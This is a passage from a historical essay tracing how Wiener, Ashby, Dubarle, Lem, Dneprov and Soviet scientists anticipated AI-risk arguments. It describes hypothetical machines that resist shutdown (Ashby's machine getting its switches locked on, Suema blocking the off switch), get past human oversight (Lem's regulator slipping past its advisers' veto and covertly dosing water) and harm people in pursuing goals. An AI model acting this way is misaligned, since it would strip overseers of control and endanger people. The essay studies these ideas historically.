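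In Wiener's account, people lose control of machines because the machines act too fast and people don't understand them well enough. Unlike Omohundro's chess robot, his machines do not resist correction. He came closest to that idea in the 1960 article, where he remarked that owners want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but that complete intelligence and complete obedience don't go together.

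Not everyone who later wrote about AI risk in English had read Wiener. Much of the modern debate took shape on the forum LessWrong. *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, a post there, treats the overlap between the 1960 article and the forum's own discussions as striking, which suggests that the article was not standard reading on the forum.

### Ashby's intelligence amplifier

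The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby supplied the idea of building a machine more intelligent than its designer. By 1948 he had finished the homeostat, a device made of four linked electrical units that kept chosen quantities within limits. When a disturbance pushed one unit out of range, that unit changed its own connections at random until the whole device became stable again. Ashby had not worked out the successful connections in advance.

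Ashby's essay "Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier" (1956) applied this to problems in general. He treated intelligence as the ability to select the right option from many. He thought a machine could multiply a person's power of selection, much as a crane lets a weak person lift a heavy load. The designer states the conditions a solution must satisfy, and the machine generates possibilities and stops when one fits.

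How long blind trial takes depends on whether the parts of a problem can be tested separately. Suppose a solution needs 20 two-way switches in the right positions. A machine that tries one random setting of all 20 every second needs about a million seconds on average, or 12 days. If it can test each switch separately, it needs about 40 seconds.

One of Ashby's examples was an economy, with upper limits on unemployment and violent crime and a lower limit on family income. The scheme includes no check that such a list is complete. A machine could produce the kind of result Wiener feared by keeping unemployment and crime below a fixed number through reducing the population.

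Ashby had already described a different danger in a December 1948 magazine article. He imagined a descendant of the homeostat in charge of social planning. It would judge every action by the effect on itself, so training it to serve people would not work for long. It would recommend that it be buried deep underground for safety, persuade people to lock its power switches in the "on" position, and direct more and more of the national budget to its own development. The article outlines the argument Omohundro made some sixty years later, including why such a machine would protect its power supply. Readers of cybernetics abroad, among them the Polish writer Stanisław Lem, could draw on Ashby as well as Wiener.

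### The governing machine

*'French' Cybernetics* (Johnson, 2014) describes how Enrique Freymann, who ran the Paris publisher Hermann, proposed *Cybernetics* to Wiener in 1947 and had a manuscript three months later. MIT's press then tried to take over the rights. According to Triclot (2010), in *La machine à gouverner*, the two sides agreed to publish jointly, and the book came out in English in both France and the United States on 22 October 1948.

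Less than ten weeks later, on 28 December, *Le Monde* printed a review by Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar whom Futuribles' *DUBARLE Dominique* describes as a philosopher trained in mathematical logic. In the review, which Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Règne machinal* (2021) reprints in full, Dubarle called the new computers probably more important than the atomic bomb. He then imagined a *machine à gouverner*, or governing machine, that would collect data on production, markets and opinion, work out the most probable developments and choose the best policy. He admitted that human affairs allow only probable forecasts, but pointed out that anti-aircraft predictors already worked with probabilities.

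Dubarle's main argument used game theory, the mathematics of strategy that John von Neumann had developed. If politics is a game, a state with the machine is the best-informed player in every part of it. Everyone else must cooperate with the state's plan or face ruin, and the state doesn't need violence to make them. Dubarle did not expect the machine soon, because the rules of human games change as people react to them. Opinion polls had just failed to predict Harry Truman's election as president. He thought prediction could become stable only if most people remained unaware of what was happening or agreed to obey a few privileged leaders. Either would lead towards a world state that would be "worse than hell" for anyone who saw it clearly.

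Wiener translated a long passage of the review in *The Human Use of Human Beings* and called it penetrating, but he disagreed about where the danger lay. He thought the governing machine was far too crude to take control of humanity by itself. He worried instead that a group of people might use such machines to control everyone else, or that leaders might govern by methods as narrow as a machine's, whether or not they used the machines. In the 1954 revised edition, he argued that officials on both sides of the Cold War were already doing something like this by making policy according to mechanical rules.

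The two positions are closer than Wiener's reply suggests, because Dubarle was also writing about the power of states. Neither man described a machine that pursues a goal its owners didn't intend. They then moved in opposite directions. By September 1950, as Triclot shows, Dubarle was telling readers of the journal *Esprit* that the means for scientific government had hardly begun to exist and that there was time to think about it. Wiener grew more worried about the machines themselves.

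Triclot thinks Dubarle's technical knowledge probably came from Wiener's book and a few articles by French computer builders. Under the grades used earlier, the governing machine therefore counts as Dubarle's own elaboration of a common source. Influence also ran from French to English, since the idea went from a French newspaper into one of the best-known English-language books of warning within two years.

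### Translations and visits

| Year | Language | Book |
|---|---|---|
| 1952 | French | *The Human Use of Human Beings* |
| 1952 | German | *The Human Use of Human Beings* |
| 1954 | Japanese | *The Human Use of Human Beings* |
| 1957 | Japanese | *Cybernetics* |
| 1958 | Russian | Both books |
| 1961 | Estonian | *Cybernetics* |
| Early 1960s | Chinese | *Cybernetics* |
| 1963 | German | *Cybernetics* |
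| 1978 | Chinese | *The Human Use of Human Beings* |
| 2014 | French | *Cybernetics* |

Translations of Wiener's popular book, which included the monkey's paw story, usually appeared first. German and French readers could have met the idea of a machine that follows its instructions literally in 1952, and Japanese readers in 1954. The argument about speed and the question of whether people would know when to switch a machine off came later, so anyone who wrote about them before 1960 is unlikely to have found them in these translations. Even *Küberneetika*, the Estonian edition of 1961, lists the 1948 text as its original, so it would not have had the new chapters.

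Japan had the closest personal link to Wiener. *Cybernetics in Japan* (Otsuki, 2023) recounts that Ikehara Shikao, who translated *The Human Use of Human Beings* into Japanese as *Ningen kikairon*, had trained under Wiener at MIT in the 1920s. The publisher Iwanami then published *Saibanetikkusu*, a translation of *Cybernetics* with a preface for Japanese readers. Wiener visited Japan in 1935 and, according to Technology and Society's *Introducing a New Archive*, returned for a lecture tour in the mid-1950s.

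Wiener also spent the academic year 1935–36 teaching at Tsinghua University in Beijing. That was more than a decade before *Cybernetics*, so the visit is poor evidence that the warnings reached China. A more likely route for the theory was the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen, who published the textbook *Engineering Cybernetics* in the United States in 1954 and returned to China the next year. But the book covers control engineering and leaves out Wiener's social warnings.

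In the Soviet Union, cybernetic theory also had a different reception from Wiener's warnings. *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (Baltic Worlds, 2009) describes how the press attacked cybernetics as a pseudo-science in the early 1950s, then praised it as a tool for building communism. Wiener went to Moscow in the summer of 1960 for an international congress on automatic control. The next year, the Soviet philosophy journal *Voprosy Filosofii* published an article in which he argued that each generation must reassess how it uses science. Wiener recalled in *God and Golem, Inc.* that the editors printed it with a considerably longer Marxist critique. Soviet philosophers therefore had direct contact with him, although the article was more about rigid social systems than dangerous machines.

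Johnson found that popular French books of the 1950s traced cybernetics to Descartes, Pascal and the physicist André-Marie Ampère, who had used the word *cybernétique* for the science of government in the 1830s. None of these references is false, but together they make an American import look more French than it was.

### Feedback without Wiener

Several people reached parts of the theory before Wiener, and they offer a rough test of whether the theory leads to the warning.

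The Russian physician and revolutionary Aleksandr Bogdanov published *Tektology*, a general science of organisation, in parts between 1913 and 1922. He described the "bi-regulator", in which two parts of a system regulate each other, much as a steam engine and its governor do. Bogdanov hoped that this science would help people run a socialist society. His 1908 novel *Red Star* shows Martians using statistics and automatic machinery to plan production, with no sign that they might lose control of the machinery.

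Ștefan Odobleja, a Romanian military doctor, published *Psychologie consonantiste* in Paris in 1938 and 1939. The book describes circular processes in the mind and body, and Romanian scholars later presented Odobleja as a founder of cybernetics. How much of Wiener's theory it contains is disputed. The book is about psychology and is not known for any warning about machines.

Hermann Schmidt, an engineer in Berlin, came closest to Wiener's programme. Around 1940 he argued that machines and living things both use closed control loops, and he wrote about the economic and cultural effects of these loops. He expected automatic control to free people from tending machines. He thought technology would be complete when humans were removed from the loop, which Wiener saw as the source of the danger.

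As far as is known, none of the three reached the warning through feedback theory. This makes sense, because a governor on a steam engine controls one known quantity, and someone can stand beside it and watch. Wiener was thinking about electronic computers, programs that learned, and plans for nuclear war, none of which existed when Bogdanov died in 1928. Timing explains less about Schmidt and Odobleja, who lived until 1968 and 1978, but three people are too few to prove much.

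In Britain, Turing and Ashby, who worked with computers or self-adjusting machines, soon wrote about losing control of them. Turing's 1951 warnings are weak evidence that the idea arose independently, since Wiener had discussed cybernetics with him at Teddington in 1947. Ashby's 1948 article is stronger evidence, because he had been publishing on self-adjusting systems since 1940 and the article includes a machine that gets people to lock its switches on, which has no counterpart in Wiener's *Cybernetics*, published the same year.

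## What did Stanisław Lem add to what he had read?

Readers outside Poland mostly know Stanisław Lem (1921–2006) for *Solaris*, a 1961 novel about a planet with a living ocean. In 1964 he published *Summa Technologiae*, a nonfiction book about what technology might eventually make possible. It draws heavily on cybernetics, as did his earlier *Dialogues* (1957). Majewski (2019), in *Excerpts from Between an Animal and a Machine*, regards *Dialogues* as the work where Lem's fascination with cybernetics is strongest.

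Lem's notes name many of his sources, which makes it easier to separate borrowing from invention in his work than in most authors'. In the fourth chapter, "Intelectronics", he takes machines that British cyberneticians had proposed and works out what might happen if someone built them. Lem changed the text for the 1967 and 1974 editions, and the English translation follows the 1974 edition, so a passage in it may have been written after 1964.

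### An amplifier nobody understands

Lem hoped that intelligent machines could rescue science. The number of scientists had been growing exponentially, which could not go on for long, and he expected the growth to level off within thirty to seventy years. Artificial researchers of roughly human ability would only delay the crisis, since their number could not grow forever either. Machines that think better than people might end it, but they would also quickly outpace human scientists.

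Lem credits Ashby's intelligence amplifier for the design and adds a figure for its power. If industrial machines multiply a worker's strength about a hundredfold, an amplifier that did the same for intelligence would raise an average IQ of about 100 to 10,000. The number is only an illustration, because IQ scores compare people with one another and no test could measure such a score.

Lem thought that a designer who writes the machine's program also fixes the limits of its intelligence. To avoid this, he proposed building the amplifier as a black box, a device that people know only by its inputs and outputs. Someone who jumps over a ditch doesn't first calculate gravity and muscle strength, and couldn't write down the equations afterwards. Engineers could likewise assemble an amplifier from parts they don't understand and judge it by its results. Nobody, including its makers, would know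 how it reached its answers. The blog post *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop* compares this with deep learning, in which engineers train a network on data instead of writing its rules.

One of Lem's examples is so unusual that it can probably be traced to the circle of the English management scientist Stafford Beer, though Lem doesn't name him at this point. Lem writes that someone had fed powdered iron to a colony of ciliates, which are single-celled organisms, so that a magnetic field would influence their movements. *The Cybernetic Brain*, Andrew Pickering's history of British cybernetics, describes nearly the same experiment, in which Beer put iron filings and dead leaves into a tank of water fleas. Beer hoped that a living colony could serve as the brain of a factory, but the attempt failed, apparently because the water filled up with tiny magnets. If this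 was Lem's source, the water fleas became ciliates as the story was retold.

### The steel mill that works too well

Beer led a research group of more than seventy people at the British company United Steel. In a paper for a symposium at the University of Illinois, he proposed giving an automatic factory a brain based on Ashby's homeostat. It would take in data about the plant and the market and, with survival as its criterion, keep reorganising itself until the company was stable in its surroundings. Managers above it would decide which factories should grow and which should die out.

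At a rolling mill in Templeborough, Beer's team reduced 19 streams of data to 12 measures and plotted them daily. They never built the brain, and human managers stood in for it. According to *The Cybernetic Brain*, Beer had not yet defined the quantity that the brain was meant to keep within limits.

Lem probably first read about the steel mill in the published volume from that symposium. *Principles of the self-organizing system* (Ashby, 1962) is in the same volume, and Lem's bibliography lists two other papers from it. Lem can't have known much about Beer personally, since he calls him an American.

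Lem immediately raises the problem of the undefined goal. A living thing tries to survive by any means, including killing other living things, and biologists don't call a hungry predator evil. He asks whether a steel mill built on the same principle may devour its rivals, and whether it should maximise output or profit. If the world stops needing steel, perhaps the mill should convert itself to making plastic, but then someone has to justify the choice of plastic. Lem reports that experts had complained that the design lacked "religion", and that Beer had answered by putting a board of owners above the brain. Lem thought this evaded the problem, because the mill would still make moral decisions whenever efficiency required it to lay off workers or cut their pay.

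A mill that must consult a manager before every such decision no longer regulates itself, but one that need not do so will affect people's lives in ways that nobody planned. A single mill could wreck a national economy by performing its task too well and bankrupting every competitor. Adding labour law to the program would protect the workforce but might push the harm onto rival firms or steelmakers abroad. Lem also says that a mill with such rules would be less efficient than one without them. This suggests, though he doesn't say so, that competition would favour the more dangerous design.

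Lem credits the general point about unforeseen results to the chapter that Wiener added to *Cybernetics* in 1961. But his steel mill differs from Wiener's bottle factory, which ruins its owner by making bottles that nobody buys. The steel mill could succeed by every measure its owners gave it while harming other people.

### The regulator and the safety brake

The obvious remedy is a more powerful regulator that makes all the factories obey labour law, compete fairly and maintain full employment. In a section called "The Dangers of Electrocracy", Lem imagines such a machine running a country's economy and considers what happens as its designers add safeguards.

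The regulator is a black box too. It learns from its mistakes, perhaps after leading the country through terrible crises, and it always acts on partial knowledge. Lem imagines that it finally reaches a stable economy, then forecasts that the population is outgrowing the means of providing for it and that living standards will begin to fall, either next year or in thirty years. It also receives data on a chemical that is harmless to health but cuts the number of days on which a woman can conceive from more than a hundred a year to several. The regulator decides to put tiny doses in the water supply. The plan works only if it is kept secret, because people who knew would drink from wells and rivers. Lem calls this kind of government "cryptocracy".

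To prevent it, the designers require the regulator to publish every planned change, and they give a human advisory body a safety brake. The advisers block the chemical. But few cases will be this clear, and the advisers usually won't know whether to use the brake. If they use it too often, regulation becomes an illusion and society slides into chaos. Lem also questions whose interests the advisers would represent. He thought that in the United States of the time, they would have stopped free health care.

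A veto doesn't change the forecast, so the regulator looks for other ways to lower births. It may arrange for people to marry later, or make small families financially attractive. If those measures fail, it tries a less direct method. Lem imagines a medicine against tooth decay that also mutates a gene. The mutation has no effect alone, but it lowers fertility when combined with another mutated gene, which an older medicine against male hair loss has already spread through the population.

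The regulator has no information about this. It finds only that births fall as more people take the tooth medicine, and it reports this to the advisers. The advisers have scientists test the medicine on animals, which show no loss of fertility because they don't take anything for hair loss. The regulator then promotes the medicine in every way it can, and over time the two genes meet often enough to slow population growth.

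Simple algebra, which Lem doesn't use, shows why the tests fail. Let x be the share of the population with the tooth gene and y the share with the hair gene, and suppose births fall in proportion to x times y. The laboratory tests one medicine at a time, so y is zero and the product is zero whatever dose the animals get. If y is 0.4 in the country at large, raising x from 0.1 to 0.5 raises the product from 0.04 to 0.20, which a search through national statistics can detect.

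The machine reports the correlation, which is all it has, so it deceives nobody, and no disclosure rule can make it reveal a cause that isn't in its data. Oversight fails because the regulator keeps searching after each veto. If 1,000 measures would lower births and the advisers would see the harm in 990 of them, the measure that eventually passes is one of the ten whose harm nobody recognises. Omohundro's chess robot also treats a barrier as a problem to solve, but it understands what the barrier is for, whereas Lem's regulator can get past its advisers without any idea of what they are trying to prevent.

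The example is weak because advisers who knew that the regulator was trying to lower births, and had just read that the tooth medicine is associated with fewer births, would have good reason to stop it whatever the animal tests showed. Lem conceded that the example was crude but defended it by pointing to thalidomide, a sedative that had recently caused severe birth defects. His more distant possibilities are harder to guard against. In a hundred years, prosperity might come with a short tail on every sixth child, which no programmer would think to forbid in advance, or with lower average intelligence, because intelligent people are harder to regulate.

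### What appears to be Lem's own

By the grades used earlier, the amplifier is an import with adaptation. The steel mill and the regulator are Lem's own elaboration of a common source, since Wiener and Ashby had already described machines that pursue a target regardless of what people forgot to mention. Dubarle had already described the ruling machine in 1948, and Wiener had made the idea widely known. Lem puts the phrase in quotation marks but doesn't name anyone.

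Lem appears to have added an explanation of how a machine could respect its safeguards and still do what people would have forbidden. Wiener had asked whether people would know when to switch a machine off, but in Lem's scenario they have advance notice and a working brake. Ashby's 1948 article describes a regulator that persuades people to lock its power switches on, whereas Lem's does nothing to protect itself. Some of this may have come from sources that are harder to check, because Lem's bibliography includes Soviet work on cybernetics as well as English-language books.

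In another section of the chapter, "Doubts and Antinomies", Lem explains why better checking might not help. At least part of the section was written after the first edition, since it cites a 1966 article and mentions a power cut in Manhattan in November 1965. Lem rejects the idea that people will always be able to follow a superior machine as pupils follow a teacher. A machine's theory of society might contain equations too long for anyone to hold in mind, and each simplified version would leave out more of the truth and still be too hard. He also gives Wiener's argument about speed a new illustration, in which a bacterium divides hundreds of times while someone reads through its full chemical description.

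Lem then imagines machines that coordinate the world economy under human supervisors. The machines' decisions are too complex for the supervisors to check without machines of their own. If the two sets of machines agree, the supervisors merely carry information from one to the other. If they disagree, as complex probabilistic machines sometimes will, the supervisors can only toss a coin. Lem concludes that a human controller "is not really controlling anything; he only thinks he is". Wiener had proposed, as a partial remedy, that human experts keep checking what machines do. Lem answers that the experts would come to depend on the machines they were checking.

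Lem considers a law against building coordinators too complex for people to assess, but dismisses it as fiction because he thinks the economy will require them. This is the least supported step in his argument. Governments have sometimes banned profitable technologies, and his only reason for treating this one as an exception is his belief that a complex society cannot run without it.

### Neither rebels nor rulers

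Lem dismissed the kind of revolt that Čapek made famous. He thought engineers would be able to make artificial people but would have no reason to, just as physicists can turn mercury into gold but don't bother. He also didn't believe the amplifier would become an "Electronic Antichrist", and thought people who feared that were attributing human motives to machines. But he allowed that machines above some level of complexity might develop personalities, though very unlike human ones, and he expected dangers that nobody could yet imagine.

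He also rejected rule by machine, which he thought possible but undesirable. His first objection was that a regulator works best when each part of the system has only the information it needs, and people want to know more than that about their society. His second was that a society's goals change, so a regulator that shares them at first may later work against them. Lem's examples are mostly capitalist, but he says the second objection also applies to a society designed by social scientists, which was a pointed remark to publish in a country with a planned economy. He wanted to use such machines to model societies and leave decisions to people, although "Doubts and Antinomies" suggests that the human role in those decisions might become a formality.

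Lem first published *Golem XIV* in 1973 and expanded it in 1981. In the plot summary given by the reader's review *Golem XIV* (blauracke, 2021), the Pentagon builds a series of supercomputers to help with warfare, ending with Golem XIV and Honest Annie. Both keep developing on their own and lose interest in their original purpose. Golem turns to philosophy and lectures to human audiences. Honest Annie stops communicating with her makers and seems to become unimaginably powerful.

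The army has lost control of both machines, but they drop their goal rather than harm anyone by pursuing a badly chosen one. Bostrom would expect few intelligent agents to do this. Golem resembles the machine in a common objection to AI risk, one clever enough to consider its assigned task beneath it. The electrocracy regulator never questions its task and is more dangerous than Golem. Lem therefore described both a machine that keeps its goal and one that abandons it, and neither gives its makers what they wanted.

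### A book that English readers could not read

Lem complained that *Summa* "sank without a trace", although Polish publishers kept reissuing it. It had been translated into Russian by 1968 and German by 1976, but the English translation, by the media scholar Joanna Zylinska, appeared only in 2013. In her introduction, Zylinska repeats Lem's story of an earlier translator who had to give up.

By then Omohundro's lecture and Bostrom's paper on instrumental convergence were already in print. Someone who read only English could have learned about *Summa* from a 2006 essay by the biophysicist Peter Butko, and could have read *Golem XIV* in translation from the mid-1980s. The steps of the electrocracy argument would have been much harder to find. The dates don't rule out influence through someone who read Polish, Russian or German, but similar reasoning or shared older sources are a likelier explanation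 than borrowing for the resemblances between Lem and the early alignment writers.

Scholars who read Lem disagree about what he was doing. Krzanowski and Polak (2021), in *The Future of AI*, look to his fiction for a vision of societies that AI might shape, whereas Konior, in *Existential Technologies*, starts from a question in *Summa* about whether people control technology or it controls them. Rothfork writes in *Lem* that Lem tries to present cybernetics and technology as morally neutral in his non-fiction, while his novel *Memoirs Found in a Bathtub* shows how technique can destroy meaning. Zylinska finds the ethical side of *Summa* the most thought-provoking.

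The chapter on intelligent machines gives some support to both Rothfork's reading and Zylinska's, though Zylinska's seems stronger here. Lem compares moral systems to geometries, which follow from axioms that people have agreed on, and this fits Rothfork's reading. But he also says that cybernetics draws in moral questions as it expands, whether or not anyone introduces them, and he offers the steel mill as proof. This fits Zylinska's.

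Zylinska's introduction reports a more damaging objection from the Polish critic Jerzy Jarzębski, who thinks Lem was wrong to assume that reason can develop without limit, past human intelligence and perhaps towards disaster. The objection counts against the amplifier and Golem, but much less against the steel mill and the tooth medicine, because a machine doesn't need great intelligence to bankrupt its competitors or to act on a correlation that nobody understands.

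## Did Soviet scientists and writers reach the worry by themselves?

By the time Lem's *Summa* appeared in Russian, a Soviet writer had been publishing stories about runaway machines for several years. Kirtchik recounts in *The Soviet scientific programme on AI* that after the press campaign against cybernetics ended, Soviet academics spent the second half of the 1950s reconciling the field with Marxism. Until Wiener's books came out in Russian in 1958, almost the only people who could read them were a few engineers with access to closed libraries.

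### Machines that evolve

Anatoly Dneprov (1919–1975), whom Larque Press (2018) describes as a physicist at an institute of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, published *Crabs on the Island* in 1958. In the story, a military engineer named Cookling and a lieutenant named Bud go to a desert island with ten crates, most of them full of iron, copper and zinc. They leave heaps of metal around the island and switch on a small solar-powered machine shaped like a crab. By the next morning it has built another. It cuts metal with an electric arc, shapes the parts inside its mouth and assembles them on a platform under its body.

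Cookling intends the crabs to be a weapon of sabotage. A single crab released behind enemy lines would produce descendants that eat the enemy's tanks, guns and factories. The crabs multiply eightfold each day, so one becomes more than 4,000 after four days. After ten days there would be about a billion, and at three kilograms each they would have used up three million tonnes of metal. Bud asks what will happen when they finish the enemy's metal and cross the border. Cookling answers that a code will stop them, but nobody in the story ever uses one.

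Cookling also wants the crabs to improve their own design. Each crab copies itself rather than the original, so small errors build up over the generations. When the metal runs out, he throws them some cobalt, which makes them attack one another, and he expects only the fastest and strongest to survive. Small, quick crabs without batteries do well until sunset, when they stop moving and huge, slow crabs eat them. This disappoints Cookling, because huge, slow crabs are poorly suited to sabotage. After a crab with an electrified shell shocks Bud, he asks how to disable the new machines. Cookling no longer knows, because they have changed too much since he designed them. At the end of Dneprov's story, a giant crab seizes Cookling by the neck and kills him with its arc, apparently because it wants his metal teeth.

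The story contains loss of control and an unusual form of goal misspecification, in which the mistake lies in a contest rather than an order. Cookling assumes that whatever wins the contest will also be good at sabotage, but it selects for survival on a small island. The crabs don't need intelligence for any of this, and Bud calls the one that kills Cookling brainless. Omohundro's chess robot protects itself because it works out that it must stay switched on, whereas the crabs develop defences such as electrified shells because those that happened to be harder to break up left more copies.

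Bud, half dead from thirst, blames clever people who use their minds to harm others. He thinks the same machines could have mined metal if someone had guided their evolution properly. But Cookling was trying to guide their evolution, so the plot supports a gloomier conclusion than Bud's.

### The machine with the scalpel

Dneprov's "Suema", from about the same time, appeared in the United States in 1962 as "Siema", in *More Soviet Science Fiction* (Yefremov, Dnieprov and colleagues). The name stands for "self-improving electronic machine". An engineer on a train tells a stranger how he built her at home, after reading Pavlov's work on the brain while recovering from an illness. She has a magnetic memory in a glass sphere, and spare circuits that switch on as she learns. She reads everything he gives her, complains that she cannot discover anything new without hands, and persuades him to add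 wheels, arms and a microscope. She is soon doing research he cannot match, and tells him his latest paper is rubbish.

The paper is about building an electronic model of the human nervous system. The engineer has convinced Suema that nothing in science matters more, and he has asked her to help. She finds that the textbooks leave out how the brain works. One night he wakes to find her holding the scalpel he had taught her to sharpen pencils with. She explains that she needs to open his skull, which will kill him, and that he ought to agree if he values his own goal. He runs for the switch, but she gets there first and knocks him down. He finally smashes her glass head with part of the bed, while she protests that she could be useful to mankind.

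This comes much closer to the modern argument than Čapek's revolt does. Suema acts on a research goal that her maker gave her, not on resentment of people or a wish to rule them, and nobody told her that his life mattered more. She also stops him from reaching the switch, although, unlike Omohundro's robot, she never works out why she needs to stay on. She can improve herself only so far, because her memory is nearly full and she cannot redesign herself. But she wants to dissect him partly to learn how to build better self-improving machines, which is one step short of Good's intelligence explosion.

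Dneprov then treats the problem as a design flaw that the engineer can fix. The stranger remarks that Suema was like a car without brakes. The engineer is delighted, because Pavlov taught that the nervous system needs inhibition as well as excitation, and he rushes off to build a safe version, which he thinks will be quite simple. Isaac Asimov, who introduced the American edition, noticed that the story had the plot of *Frankenstein* without its usual moral that people should leave such things alone.

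### What could Dneprov have read?

Cookling mentions only Darwin as a source. John von Neumann had been lecturing on machines that copy themselves since the late 1940s, but according to Freitas and Merkle's *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), only a few specialists knew this work until *Scientific American* explained it in 1955. Dneprov then had three years to hear of it before his story was published. However, his crab works differently from von Neumann's machine, which follows a stored description of itself and passes on a copy of that description. The crab compares each copy with its own body instead.

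A closer match is a 1956 article by the American mathematician Edward F. Moore, which Freitas and Merkle regard as the first proposal to put such machines to use. Moore's "artificial living plants" were to run on sunlight and take their materials from air, water and soil. Dneprov's crabs run on sunlight, take in seawater to charge their batteries and extract silicon from sand. Either Dneprov had heard of Moore's idea, or he worked out for himself what energy and materials a machine could use on a beach.

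American magazines had also been printing stories about self-copying machines for decades. *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*, a history of the theme, starts its American examples with S. Fowler Wright's "Automata" (1929), in which machines design their own offspring and people die out. It says "Crabs" echoes Philip K. Dick's "Second Variety" (1953), about self-reproducing weapons that escape their makers. The resemblance is only general, since Dick's robots design their successors, while Dneprov's change through copying errors. Soviet publishers were unlikely to translate a story about Western robots killing Soviet soldiers, though a physicist who read English might have come across it.

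Dneprov certainly followed American technology, since the engineer in "Suema" mentions a 1952 American machine that recognised speech. The story also mentions cybernetics by name. A Russian author didn't need to read English to know the basic plot, because Aleksei Tolstoy had adapted Čapek's robot play for the Soviet stage in 1924.

So neither story should be graded "no contact". The machines that escape control in "Crabs" are best graded as Dneprov's own elaboration of a common source, which was Darwin's theory combined with an idea about self-copying machines that was already in print. The misdirected research goal in "Suema" fits the same grade. Its common source was cybernetics, and the material Dneprov added came mostly from Pavlov. Wiener had written about machines that take instructions literally, but nothing in his books of that period resembles a machine that harms its maker to finish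 the work he gave it.

### Kolmogorov and his critics

Andrei Kolmogorov, a founder of modern probability theory, made the best-known Soviet case for thinking machines. In a 1961 lecture, "Automata and Life", he asked whether machines could reproduce and evolve into better ones, feel emotions, and set themselves problems that their constructors had not given them. Aksel Berg and Ernest Kolman published the lecture in their 1963 collection, *The Possible and the Impossible in Cybernetics*, and it was reprinted with a reply by Kolman in the sequel, *Cybernetics Expected and Cybernetics Unexpected* (Berg, Kol'man and Pekelis, 1968).

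Kolmogorov thought that a machine could, in principle, think. If "thinking" is something an observer can test for, such as the ability to discuss science or literature intelligently, then a machine that passes the test is thinking, whatever it is made of. Some opponents appealed to the result in mathematical logic that any sufficiently rich formal system contains questions it cannot settle, and claimed that only people could find the answers. Kolmogorov replied that this argument would prove that people can't think either, since nobody can answer every question. The number of cells in the brain didn't discourage him either, because he thought a model of conscious thinking might need far fewer parts than a model of the whole brain. He estimated that a slalom skier processes more information in ten seconds than a mathematician does in forty seconds of hard thought. He was much less impressed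 by the machines of his day, and made fun of one that composed songs by splicing together old ones.

Kolmogorov came close to a reason for concern. He pointed out that the aims of an evolving system change as it evolves, and asked who sets its purpose if not the system itself. But he did not draw the natural conclusion that machines able to evolve may not keep the aims people gave them. He praised a Lem story about a machine that wants to control humanity, but only as inventive fiction. The "silly and senseless fear" of automata that he dismissed was the fear that being explained and imitated degrades people, not the fear of being overpowered. Kolmogorov cited Turing's paper on whether machines can think and widened its question to include minds unlike ours, so his claim about artificial minds is an import with adaptation.

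His fellow mathematician Sergei Sobolev went further and called cybernetic machines the people of the future, who would probably be more accomplished than people today. Sobolev seems to have found this exciting. The scientists in this debate who were most willing to believe in superior machines did not call them dangerous. A philosopher who thought machines would never think discussed the danger at the greatest length.

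That philosopher was Kolman, a Marxist who had defended cybernetics in public as early as 1954. He was calm partly because he thought machines serve human purposes. He quoted an encyclopedia article in which Kolmogorov wrote that even the most complex machines only carry out auxiliary operations towards goals that people have set. Kolman added that a machine could improve itself only if a designer had given it that ability. All of this is true of Suema, whose designer woke up to a scalpel because of the goal he had given her. Wiener's point in 1960 was that people can know where a machine's goal came from without knowing what the machine will do to achieve it.

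Kolman's other reason was political. He knew Wiener's warnings well. He quoted a lecture in which Wiener brought up the golem and Čapek's robots, and said that cybernetic devices could build better and better devices. He also recalled Wiener telling him in Naples that he feared cybernetics might help to destroy humanity. But Kolman wrote that Wiener "was not a Marxist" and had not understood that the danger came from capitalism. So Kolman learned of the worry from Wiener rather than reaching it independently, and he rejected it.

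The settings of Dneprov's stories fit Kolman's view surprisingly well. Cookling works for an Admiralty and is killed by his own invention, while Suema's designer is a Soviet pensioner whose mistake can be corrected. But the pensioner's machine still tries to kill him, even though he has no employer to exploit anyone and no enemy to defeat. Social ownership might have prevented Cookling's project, but it would not have prevented Suema's attack.

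Berg and colleagues also included a technical objection from the biologist K. Trincher. Trincher argued that every machine wears out as it works, including the parts that hold its program, and that it cannot find replacement instructions in its surroundings. Trincher concluded that a line of machines must decay, while living things can go on becoming more complex. "Crabs" already contained an answer: most copying errors do make a crab worse, but the other crabs eat the bad copies and the good copies multiply.

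Soviet scientists' silence is weak evidence of what they privately believed. Asimov observed in the American anthology that stories warning where society was heading were the most likely to embarrass a Soviet author. The same pressure would have applied to a mathematician who wanted to say that socialism could not control its machines.

### From thinking to control

Dneprov himself ended up a sceptic. Kirtchik retells his 1961 story "The Game", in which 1,400 mathematicians in a stadium spend several hours passing ones and zeros to one another by fixed rules. They learn afterwards that they have translated a Portuguese sentence into Russian, although none of them understood what they were doing. The organiser concludes that machines can't think. The American philosopher John Searle published a very similar argument, the Chinese room, in 1980.

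But the stadium did produce a translation. If a system can translate without understanding, it can also do damage without understanding, as the crabs do. Soviet debate tended to treat whether machines think and whether they are dangerous as one question, so an argument that they don't think could pass for an argument that they are safe. Kirtchik finds that scepticism about machine thought extended well beyond orthodox Marxists. Many Soviet scholars held that thought is creative and social, the product of generations of people living and working together, and that a computer could only be a tool. The philosopher Evald Ilyenkov argued in 1966 that the supposed problem of man and machine was really about relations between people.

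By the 1970s, Soviet AI researchers had largely shifted from asking whether machines could think to asking what they could control. Germogen Pospelov, a former air force general who led the field at the Academy of Sciences, said in 1986 that artificial intelligence in the literal sense "does not exist and will not exist", while asking for more money and staff to develop it. He and his colleagues wanted systems to help manage oil fields, industries and eventually the national economy. Mikhail Botvinnik, a former world chess champion, spent years on a chess program meant to reason like a grandmaster. It never played well enough to compete, but he proposed using its method to schedule repairs at power stations, and later to plan the Soviet economy 15 and 25 years ahead.

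Lem had given his regulator in *Summa* roughly this job, and the dangers he described there did not depend on whether the regulator could think.

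## Did West German engineers see superior machines as a danger?

In West Germany, the best-known advocate of thinking machines was the engineer Karl Steinbuch (1917–2005). He had no doubt that machines could in principle think, and he thought computers might one day be more intelligent than people. He seems not to have found this alarming, although West Germans had been arguing for years about whether automation would make them masters or slaves of their machines.

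### A circuit that learns

Steinbuch trained as a physicist and led development at Standard Elektrik Lorenz (SEL), a Stuttgart electronics company. His team there built the ER 56, which a profile in RZ-Mitteilungen (1997) describes as Europe's first fully transistorised digital computer. In 1958 he became a professor in Karlsruhe.

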